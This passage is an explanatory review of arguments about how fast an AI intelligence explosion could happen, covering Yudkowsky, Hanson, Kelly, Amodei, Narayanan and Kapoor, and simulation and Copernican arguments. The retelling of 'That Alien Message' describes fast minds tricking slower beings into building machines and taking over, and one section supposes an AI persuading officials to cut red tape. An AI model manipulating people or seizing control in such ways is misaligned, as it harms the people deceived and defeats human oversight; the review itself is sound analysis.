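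Phil Goetz reports similar evidence in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. But such lists may stay about the same length because readers can remember only so many great discoveries, and Goetz himself thinks this limited attention explains much of the pattern.

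How much faster minds would help depends on why extra scientists add so little. If discoveries have to come in order, they would help a great deal, because they would reach each step sooner. They would help less if the remaining problems are simply harder. One commenter who had worked on graphene recalled that the early experiments were simple and each later one was far more complicated than the last. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, which he thinks waste the people they add. If he is right, machines might benefit more than people do from greater numbers, and speed would be less of a special advantage.

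Companies' hiring decisions provide some evidence for serial depth. The chip maker Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though not easily. Because it chose not to, Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on ones that nobody had made yet. Carl Shulman suggested that Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company.

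A fast mind also has an advantage over a group of slower ones, because it can do the group's tasks in turn without explaining its ideas to colleagues. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would take a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Groups benefit when their members approach a problem differently, though a single fast mind could also try several approaches one after another.

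Computers can already carry out very long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a 2013 processor performs about 10¹⁴ steps in a day, a hundred times as many. The comparison shows how many dependent steps a machine can fit into a short time, but not how much thinking it does, because a remark contains far more thought than a processor step such as a multiplication.

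The number of steps history needed is much harder to estimate. Yudkowsky guesses that the sixteen years in which his own views on speed changed contained about twenty days of thoughts that built on one another. If the history of science is similar, a mind that always kept building on its own thoughts could compress it a great deal, even at human speed. But much of the thousand years was spent on things other than this cumulative thinking, and faster thinking would shorten only some of them.

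### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) works out what would happen if chip designers ran on the chips they designed. The post starts with a person who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. This person is slightly richer, but the gain never produces further gains. Someone who reinvests the payments gets exponential growth. To tell the two apart, Yudkowsky suggests giving each person an extra $10,000 and checking whether it changes how fast their income grows afterwards.

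Yudkowsky applies the same test to Intel. Suppose its engineers received computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guesses that chips would then improve only slightly faster, doubling in perhaps 17 months instead of 18. One commenter thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much chip design relies on simulation, and that engineers with ten-year-old machines couldn't do the work at all. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would just link many old machines together.

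The result changes if the engineers are emulations. Yudkowsky imagines the entire economy running on the chips, including customers and investors, and assumes that robots and sensors keep up. Better chips then make everyone faster, including the engineers designing the next chips.

The model depends on whether chip progress follows calendar time or the subjective time of the engineers. Chips might double in speed every 18 calendar months, whoever designs them, or after every 18 months of work as the engineers experience it. Past data can't distinguish these hypotheses, because every engineer so far has lived one subjective year per calendar year. The second is more plausible because engineers' work is what makes chips faster.

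Yudkowsky once raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph showed computing power growing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that improving chips might get harder at the same rate as machines got better at it. Yudkowsky objects that this would be a strange coincidence. Minds running a million times as fast as people could live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and he finds it hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce a new chip.

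Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, and shifted when the bank stopped. A regularity may depend on a condition that has never changed, such as the speed of engineers' brains. The critique is a good reason to doubt that the old curve would hold if that speed changed, but it doesn't show what the new curve would be.

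Yudkowsky derives a new curve from the old one by changing only the kind of time it is plotted against. Here t is calendar time, y is subjective time, and s is the speed of computers, with units chosen so that s grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each unit of research time.

With human engineers: s = eᵗ

If progress follows subjective time: s = eʸ

If the engineers run on the chips: dy/dt = s, so dy/dt = eʸ

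The last line means that subjective time passes at the speed of the current chips. The equation's solution is:

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the computers is 1/(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, both speed and subjective time therefore go to infinity.

With a doubling time of 18 months, one unit of time is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. If the engineers start at human speed, C is one unit, so the equation reaches infinity after about 26 months. Yudkowsky's simpler calculation gives 36 months, because the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on. The equation gives a shorter time because its engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately, rather than only when a doubling is complete.

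| Speed compared with the start | Human engineers | Engineers who speed up after each doubling | Engineers who speed up continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 times | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 64 times | 108 months | 35.4 months | 25.6 months |
| Infinite | never | 36 months | 26 months |

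No real computer is infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky doesn't forecast one. His method works with any curve of progress, including one with interruptions. He supposes that chips stop improving until engineers make a breakthrough that takes ten years of work. If this happened at the start, before anyone had sped up, the delay would last ten calendar years. Engineers already running 64 times as fast would still experience ten years of work, but only about 57 calendar days would pass.

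The finite end date depends on the exponential curve. If each subjective year added a fixed amount of speed instead of multiplying it, subjective time would grow exponentially but stay finite at every date. Besides thinking time, the curve reflects growing resources. As Yudkowsky notes elsewhere, Intel kept up its pace by putting exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of chips. That growth can continue in his model because the whole economy speeds up with the engineers. A laboratory with a fixed number of fast researchers and a fixed budget would probably fall behind the curve.

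### People who pay for their speed

Hanson complained in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. Such models typically include workers, equipment and the share of income that people invest. In Yudkowsky's equation, nobody has to pay for the new chips, and everyone switches to them immediately. Hanson also argued that the growth rate need not rise in a loop where each factor increases the next. In a savings account, for example, interest raises the balance, which then earns more interest, but the growth rate stays the same.

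Hanson's forecast also starts with emulations, but he treats them as workers in a market. A company with the hardware can copy a skilled worker almost immediately, so investment in computers directly increases the supply of labour. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected this to make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with roughly fifteen years now. That speedup would not require any mind to be cleverer than a person.

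Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that, over a wide range, running an emulation twice as fast costs about twice as much. For the same money, an employer could then have one very fast worker or many ordinary ones, and would choose according to whether the steps of the job had to be done in order. Managers would often run faster than their staff, and retired emulations could run slowly to make their savings last.

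Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's growth estimates were too low because they mainly counted extra workers. He expected more from faster or larger minds, and most of all from better-designed ones. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always true. Hanson replied that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it's negligible. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect faster growth than Hanson estimated, but he conceded that he could predict only the direction of the effect, not its size.

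### Speed without greater intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks what a speed explosion would look like to the people in it. He imagines a society of software people in a simulated world. If the computer speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they can't tell unless they can see the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. If the speed rose as steeply as in Yudkowsky's equation, they would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of outside time, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt.

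People outside would see the society become too fast to follow. For a while they could record it and watch in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thinks they might eventually see only what looked like noise. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has occurred if neither the people inside the society nor those outside it experience one.

Whether the members of a sped-up society notice the change hardly matters for forecasts of technology. A society running 64 times as fast could send out 64 years' worth of inventions every calendar year, even if life felt normal to its members. What it could invent would depend on its surroundings. Hutter notes that people confined to a simulated world would find it hard or impossible to discover new physics there.

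If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information per subjective hour. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the minds more information but less time to think about it.

Speed also doesn't help at all with some problems. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't play any better by running a million times faster. Hutter adds that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If it wouldn't, there may be discoveries that no human mind would reach, however fast it ran. In other problems, the line between speed and intelligence is less clear. A chess program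 with more time can look further ahead and find better moves, so a faster computer makes it a stronger player.

A society of fast minds could not speed up everything around it. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers minds running a million times as fast as people. To them, a message that takes a fifth of a second to cross the world would seem to take more than two days. The post compares this to life before the telegraph and predicts that distant groups would develop separate cultures. A chip generation that still took 18 months would feel like one and a half million years. One commenter pointed out that a software mind could slow itself down while it waited, which would make the delay easier to bear without reducing the actual time it took.

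### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen to the doubling of computing speeds once computers did the research. His 1996 article on the subject predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers noted that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the article obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that faster hardware would probably not be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion.

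One reason was that new chips require new factories, which take a long time to build. An AI would improve faster by rewriting its own software or spreading onto existing computers. It would turn to chip factories only if those methods were exhausted.

Processors had also almost stopped getting faster at steps that depend on one another. Growth in this serial speed broke down around 2004, and Intel's new factories had done little to increase it since. The 2008 model avoided this problem by assuming that designers had not yet spread the emulated brains over as many processors as possible. A brain does billions of things in parallel, so adding processors could speed up an emulation for a while. But once every part of the brain had its own processor, adding more would allow more emulations to run without making any of them faster.

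Yudkowsky also expected better algorithms to matter more than better hardware, and used chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. About a decade later, Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 on an ordinary desktop processor. Better algorithms can also make a mind faster by reducing the number of steps each thought takes. Yudkowsky thought the first advanced AI would probably waste many steps, so improving its software might speed up its thinking enormously, though perhaps only once.

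He took seriously the possibility that the first such AI would think slowly while using much of the world's available computing power. It would then be hard to speed up with more hardware, though its inefficient software would leave more room for improvement. He still expected extremely fast thinking eventually, because processors already carried out sequences of steps much faster than neurons, but he couldn't say when. He compared a fast-thinking AI to a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It would sometimes wait for the outside world, but it would also work on getting faster tools, so he thought the total wait might not look very long from outside.

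## The argument that the physical world sets the pace

Yudkowsky thought that a fast civilisation might spend little time in total waiting for the outside world. His critics think it would spend most of its time waiting, because most progress depends on cells, telescopes, factories and courts, which work at their own pace.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the opposing belief in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was answering a scenario in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds better machines. Kelly agreed that machines smarter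 than people were probably possible and might arrive well before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after one appeared.

Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the necessary measurements. Those have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because metabolism is slow. He also thinks that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

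A computer can run a model of a cell much faster than the cell lives, but Kelly argues that simulation doesn't remove the delay, because someone has to check the model against real cells in calendar time. If a model predicts that a drug will keep mice alive for an extra year, the calculation may take a minute, but the direct test takes at least a year. This argument is strongest for new models. Once a model has passed enough tests, people can rely on it without repeating them, as engineers do when they design a bridge.

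Biologists report similar limits. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists the maximum growth rate of cells and the speeds at which enzymes work and proteins fold. Automated laboratories can organise experiments around these processes but can't speed up the processes themselves.

This argument need not treat human speed as a standard. A cell that divides once a day does so whether a person or a machine is watching, so a machine studying it would wait just as long as a person. Someone could therefore accept all of von Baer's claims about the tempo of observers and still agree with Kelly. Research on human ageing is slow because people age slowly, but that limit comes from the body being studied rather than from how fast the researcher thinks.

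The argument becomes anthropocentric if a forecaster treats a delay that people created as a law of nature. The length of a clinical trial includes both the time a drug takes to work and the months that staff spend finding patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could shorten the search by matching patients to trials from their health records. Doctors would still have to wait five years to learn how many patients survive that long.

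### How waiting limits a speedup

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of it can use them. The same formula gives the gain when only part of a project speeds up:

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and N is how many times faster that part becomes. A ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the eight years shrink to 29 days, but the two years of waiting remain. The project then takes two years and a month, so it is 4.8 times as fast. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the project takes two years and four minutes.

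| Share of the project that is thinking | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Speedup if thinking is a million times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 99 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The formula also shows how much waiting a given speedup allows. A century of progress can fit into one year only if waiting took up no more than 1% of the century. A thousand years can fit into a working day, as in Bostrom's example of an emulation sped up a million times, only if people spent less than about nine hours of the thousand years waiting for anything other than thought.

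Some fields spend a much larger share of their time waiting than others. Yudkowsky puts high-energy physics, which depends on slow and expensive accelerators, at one extreme and theoretical mathematics at the other. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* likewise expects formal subjects to speed up first, because a language such as Lean can check results automatically. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) supposes that AI does every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people. It concludes that what remains scarce would include physical evidence, validation, trust and institutions with the authority to decide, except in fields where the whole cycle of research can be carried out on a computer.

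*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed division between the two parts. That may be reasonable for a given program, but a research project can change. If faster researchers found a way to halve the two years of experiments, the upper limit would rise from 5 to 10.

The formula also describes one project at a time. Faster researchers could start many more projects, each of which would still take two years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to work that people share with AI, points to Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpart under which extra processors do more work in the same time.

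### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asks the same question about "marginal returns to intelligence". He imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would limit them.

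He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), the laws of physics, and the unpredictability of some systems. In weather-like systems, the returns from better measurement can fall steeply. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about ten days.

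Amodei nevertheless expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of that progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He also thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do. CRISPR is his best example. Scientists had known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If Amodei is right, biology has often advanced slowly because nobody had the right idea, rather than because experiments took a long time.

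He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. Experiments take time, and researchers need some of the results before they can design the next ones:

Minimum time = number of rounds that must happen in order × time per round

A treatment that needs five successive rounds of six-month animal experiments will take two and a half years, whoever designs them. Researchers can run thousands of experiments in each round, and may learn enough to need fewer rounds, but each round still has to wait for the results of the one before it.

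Amodei admits that a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years may sound absurd, but he is more open to it than to a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average speed, but a fixed delay of nine months would ruin a one-year plan and barely affect a ten-year one. Even a decade would be too short to confirm some results. Amodei notes that if AI doubled the human lifespan in that time, people might not know yet.

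Other delays depend on how good the ideas are. Clinical trials are often long and large because the drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He also expects AI to get round some limits over time, for example by developing experiments on cells to replace slower ones on animals.

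A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that Amodei still gives the limits too much weight, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating the tenfold figure as a ceiling. Amodei presents it as a guess, and his willingness to consider a thousand years suggests that he doesn't hold it very firmly. But anyone who makes this objection still needs to explain how a particular wait would get shorter.

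### Speed limits on the spread of AI

Even a finished invention has little effect until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and argue that each happens at its own pace.

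The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence at length in its reply. The two researchers had compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in unexpected ways. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

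They make a similar point about learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road at each stage. AI systems that learn about medicine or economic policy will need experiments on people, and societies probably won't let those experiments expand as quickly as software can.

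*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the view that the main limits lie outside the AI systems and would therefore remain even if the systems improved themselves. It also says that many of these limits *should* lie outside, which is partly a recommendation that a society could reject. For example, a law that requires a two-year trial would no longer delay products if it were repealed.

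The AI Futures Project replies that the keenest users set the pace of adoption, not cautious institutions. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. The group also thinks that only a few adopters matter much. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside a company. The resulting AI could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

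The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly forecasting when AI will change society, while the AI Futures Project is mainly forecasting when AI companies will have extremely capable systems. Both could be right for a while if companies have very capable AI but society changes slowly. They disagree more sharply about whether such an AI could then do in months what institutions normally do in decades. Doctors who ask chatbots about treatment plans show that people adopt useful tools quickly, but this use doesn't shorten clinical trials.

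### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky replies to the physical argument by pointing out that most laboratories stop work overnight so that the researchers can sleep. If instruments were the main limit, closing overnight would be very wasteful. In astronomy and high-energy physics, where instruments are the main limit, staff schedule every minute of their use. He concludes that in most fields the researchers' brains are the slowest part of the research.

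This is good evidence that many laboratories have equipment to spare, but it supports only a modest speedup. A laboratory that keeps its instruments busy for 40 hours a week could use them at most about four times as much. Beyond that, faster researchers would need more instruments. An empty laboratory also doesn't show that the next result could have come sooner, because cells may still be growing and samples drying after everyone has left.

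Faster researchers could also make faster equipment worth building. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has had much reason to build very fast robotic arms, because slow human brains would have held up the work. If brains stopped being the limit, investors would get the best returns from improving whatever limited the work instead. Today's laboratory tools reflect their users' speed, so they are a poor guide to the tools that much faster researchers would build.

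*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, describes how those researchers might save time by running experiments faster, making them smaller, running more of them at once and choosing better ones. As an example of running many at once, it cites an automated system that tests 1,536 compounds in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A laboratory could also drop a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower, and repeat the experiment thousands of times while someone carried the weights back up the stairs.

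The post also cites the Second World War, and lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as products of those six years. It gives a subjective estimate that innovation went three or four times as fast as before. The list credits the war with somewhat too much, since Britain was already building radar stations in the late 1930s and a German jet flew a few days before the fighting began. Still, progress evidently sped up when governments paid for it, even though the physical world was the same.

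Yudkowsky himself gives the main counter-argument, that new instruments take much longer to build than new software. He illustrates the possible effect with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Splitting atoms release most of their neutrons at once, but about 0.6% emerge later, from the fragments. The chain reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released at once had produced the same growth per generation on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

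Instruments may similarly hold back an AI's growth, even if they are a small part of the work, as long as growth can't continue without them. With enough uranium, the reactor's prompt neutrons would have sustained the reaction by themselves, and the delay would no longer have mattered. Likewise, an AI that could keep improving through software alone would not need to wait for new instruments, though it might need more computing power, which could also be a bottleneck.

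Yudkowsky thought protein science might offer a quick way to better instruments. In 2013 he wrote that if a machine could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (molecule-scale factories) would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold now predicts protein structures so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the factories have not followed. This suggests that the remaining steps were larger than he implied, though it doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and he had a superintelligence in mind. AlphaFold has replaced a great many experiments, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

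### How much a fast mind could learn from little data

How many experiments a mind needs depends on how much it can learn from each one. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second for about a month and a half. The 4.2 million bits form a picture from another universe, and the next picture comes ten years later.

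The whole world works on the pictures, and after three of them physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the other universe. Much later, people realise that the aliens sending the pictures are slow and not very bright. The humans get access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that build the first of a series of tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast.

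Yudkowsky argues that people use very little of the information in what they see. Each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but human scientists come nowhere near that limit. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He complains that when people hear that something has a limit, they assume the limit is close to what they are used to.

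The story makes that point well, but it also shows why thinking isn't enough. After the first picture, two theories survive ten years of work by a planet of geniuses. In one, the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other, it encodes a kind of computer program. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide between them, and the third picture forces a major change to the winning theory. The same data can fit several theories, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The humans also save a great deal of work by reading about experiments the aliens have already done.

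Yudkowsky's webcam example has the same weakness. Having general relativity as a hypothesis is different from knowing it is true. Near the Earth's surface, the theory's predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by around one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Amodei says that particle physicists are in a similar position today, with many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might help them most by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator.

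Sometimes the data exist but nobody has used them. *Think Twice* points out that the Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. It also reports that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels. They could only do so because they had seen him before. A mind that learns quickly from a little new data has usually had a lot of earlier data, and AI systems have plenty of earlier data in some subjects and very little in others.

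The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so no law of nature required self-driving cars to take decades. The group thinks the cars were worse than people at learning from data, and it sees no reason why future AI should remain worse or stop at the human level.

This is a strong reply to the claim that machines must learn slowly, but a weaker one to the claim that people will want proof. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, however quickly it had learned. A fleet of 30,000 cars could cover that distance by driving 10,000 miles each, but a regulator would first have to allow that many unproven cars on the road.

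Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for many tasks the relevant data don't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating and running companies, but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things. Learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because building one would require knowing what customers want before they have shown it by buying. He therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only through slow and expensive use in the real world.

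Reed accepts that programming is an exception, because a program's text is the thing itself rather than a description of it. His argument is also less convincing for skills that carry over from one task to another. A good negotiator, for example, does better than a beginner even in an unfamiliar industry. How far AI skills carry over is uncertain, and Reed calls part of his case a guess.

### A simulated dilemma for fast takeoff

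*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) turns the physical argument into a computer simulation. An agent has 100 hypotheses to test. Confirming one improves the agent's score and may make others testable, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The value of a hypothesis can also depend on which others the agent has confirmed. Most of the scenarios include false leads, which are hypotheses that never help.

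Intelligence in this model is the probability, β, that the agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. A "regular" agent has a β of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one 0.9. If r is the share of available hypotheses that would help, the chance of picking a useful one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

When half the hypotheses would help, the regular agent picks a useful one 55% of the time and the superintelligent agent 95%, so the speedup from greater intelligence is only 1.7-fold. When one in a hundred would help, the chances are about 11% and 90%, and the speedup is more than 8-fold. The speedup can never exceed 9-fold, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

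Every test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. Luuk set this time to 1 unit when the tests are digital and 100 when they are physical. In some scenarios, ten important hypotheses also needed authorisation, which made them take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table shows how long an agent took, on average over 100 runs, to make all the gains it could.

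| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no false leads | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three false leads per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine false leads per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine false leads per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
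| The same, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for fast takeoff in the first two rows. Intelligence hardly helps when the remaining tasks are easy, because even a regular agent soon finds what works. It helps a great deal when they are hard, but mainly because the regular agent takes longer, while the superintelligent agent needs about the same time in both cases. In physical research, where hard problems are common, each test is also slow. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis took 902 units there, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

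The authorisation delays illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external limits. In the digital scenario, they made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. The regular agent lost more time, 56 units against 41, but this was a smaller proportion of the time it already took.

The dilemma is weaker than it sounds. A takeoff is fast if it takes little calendar time, even if a less intelligent agent would not have taken much longer. If one unit were a day, the superintelligent agent would finish the easy scenario in under two weeks, which is fast despite its small advantage over the regular agent. Luuk accepts that digital research can combine hard problems with fast tests, but treats it as an exception. The result therefore counts against takeoffs that need new physical discoveries, and much less against those that need only better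 software.

The maximum speedup of 9 times also depends on the inputs. Luuk chose a β of 0.1 for the regular agent without measuring how often human scientists pick the best hypothesis. Compared with an agent whose β was 0.0009, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast. The simulation can show how the parts of the argument relate to each other, but not how much faster than people an AI would be.

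Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. A clever agent might invent a quicker test, or one that checks many hypotheses at once. Luuk answers that the agent would first have to spend time validating the new method, but concedes that later tests could then be much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The model also has agents test one hypothesis at a time. With a thousand test benches, even an unintelligent agent could try everything available in each round, and the total time would depend mainly on how many discoveries had to be made in sequence. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel often can't shorten the important ones, such as those that track a result over many years.

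In the model, thinking takes no time. The regular agent moves from one test to the next without a pause, whereas human researchers may spend months analysing a result and planning the next experiment. A faster mind would save those months, but the simulation doesn't measure this saving because even its slowest agent thinks instantly.

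## Copernican arguments for and against fast forecasts

Another objection to fast forecasts applies the Copernican principle to time, so that nobody may assume without evidence that their own century is special. Unlike the objection that experiments and factories would hold back a fast mind, it doesn't depend on how long particular things take. Yudkowsky uses the same principle in the opposite direction in his antiprediction, to deny that human timescales deserve any preference. Which side the principle favours therefore depends on what it is applied to.

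### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform humanity soon. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes they will last at least another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover about 0.03% of those 300,000 years. DeBoer asks why anyone should expect such a short span to contain the most important period.

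He adds that people tend to overrate their own time because they see everything from their own point of view. He accepts that someone could live at a special moment, but thinks the claim calls for "extreme skepticism" and extraordinary evidence. He lists Yudkowsky, Hanson and the blogger Scott Alexander among the people who ignore this rule.

This makes the rule far more demanding than Yudkowsky's antiprediction. Evidence has to overcome odds of about 3,000 to 1, rather than 14 to 1.

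### Years, people or progress

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander first checks deBoer's argument against the past. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. By deBoer's reckoning, there was only a 1-in-3,000 chance that he would be alive at the time. But it isn't surprising that he was, because nuclear war was impossible for almost all of human history.

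Alexander then adapts an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. The chance that an event falls in our time depends on what such events are spread evenly over.

| Events spread evenly over | Example | Chance that it falls in our time |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | The life of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The most important invention so far | 15% |

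deBoer's figure is right for asteroids, which arrive at the same rate however many people there are. But larger populations produce more playwrights, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the figure doesn't apply to playwrights. deBoer also mentions this percentage, but uses it to suggest that the present is less crowded than many believe.

Inventions are harder to measure. During deBoer's lifetime, yearly world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion, which is two thirds of all growth in output. But this measure makes a small improvement to a modern tractor look bigger than the invention of farming. Alexander therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally, and the share falls to about 20%. Similar calculations with productivity give 35% on an ordinary scale and 15% on a logarithmic one, and he settles on 15%.

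He extends the argument from inventions to AI by using Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. Since there have been two such changes, he doubles 15% to get a 30% chance of another in a lifetime. A 30% chance means odds of only a little over 2 to 1 against, so fairly ordinary evidence could reverse them.

These figures are less solid than the one for asteroids. A tripling of output makes up a fifth of all progress only if there have been five triplings, which requires a starting economy of about $0.5 trillion. If the count starts with five million people who each produce $1,000 worth of goods a year, the share falls to about 11%. The 30% figure also depends on the coming lifetime containing as much progress as deBoer's has so far, and the two sides disagree about the pace of future progress.

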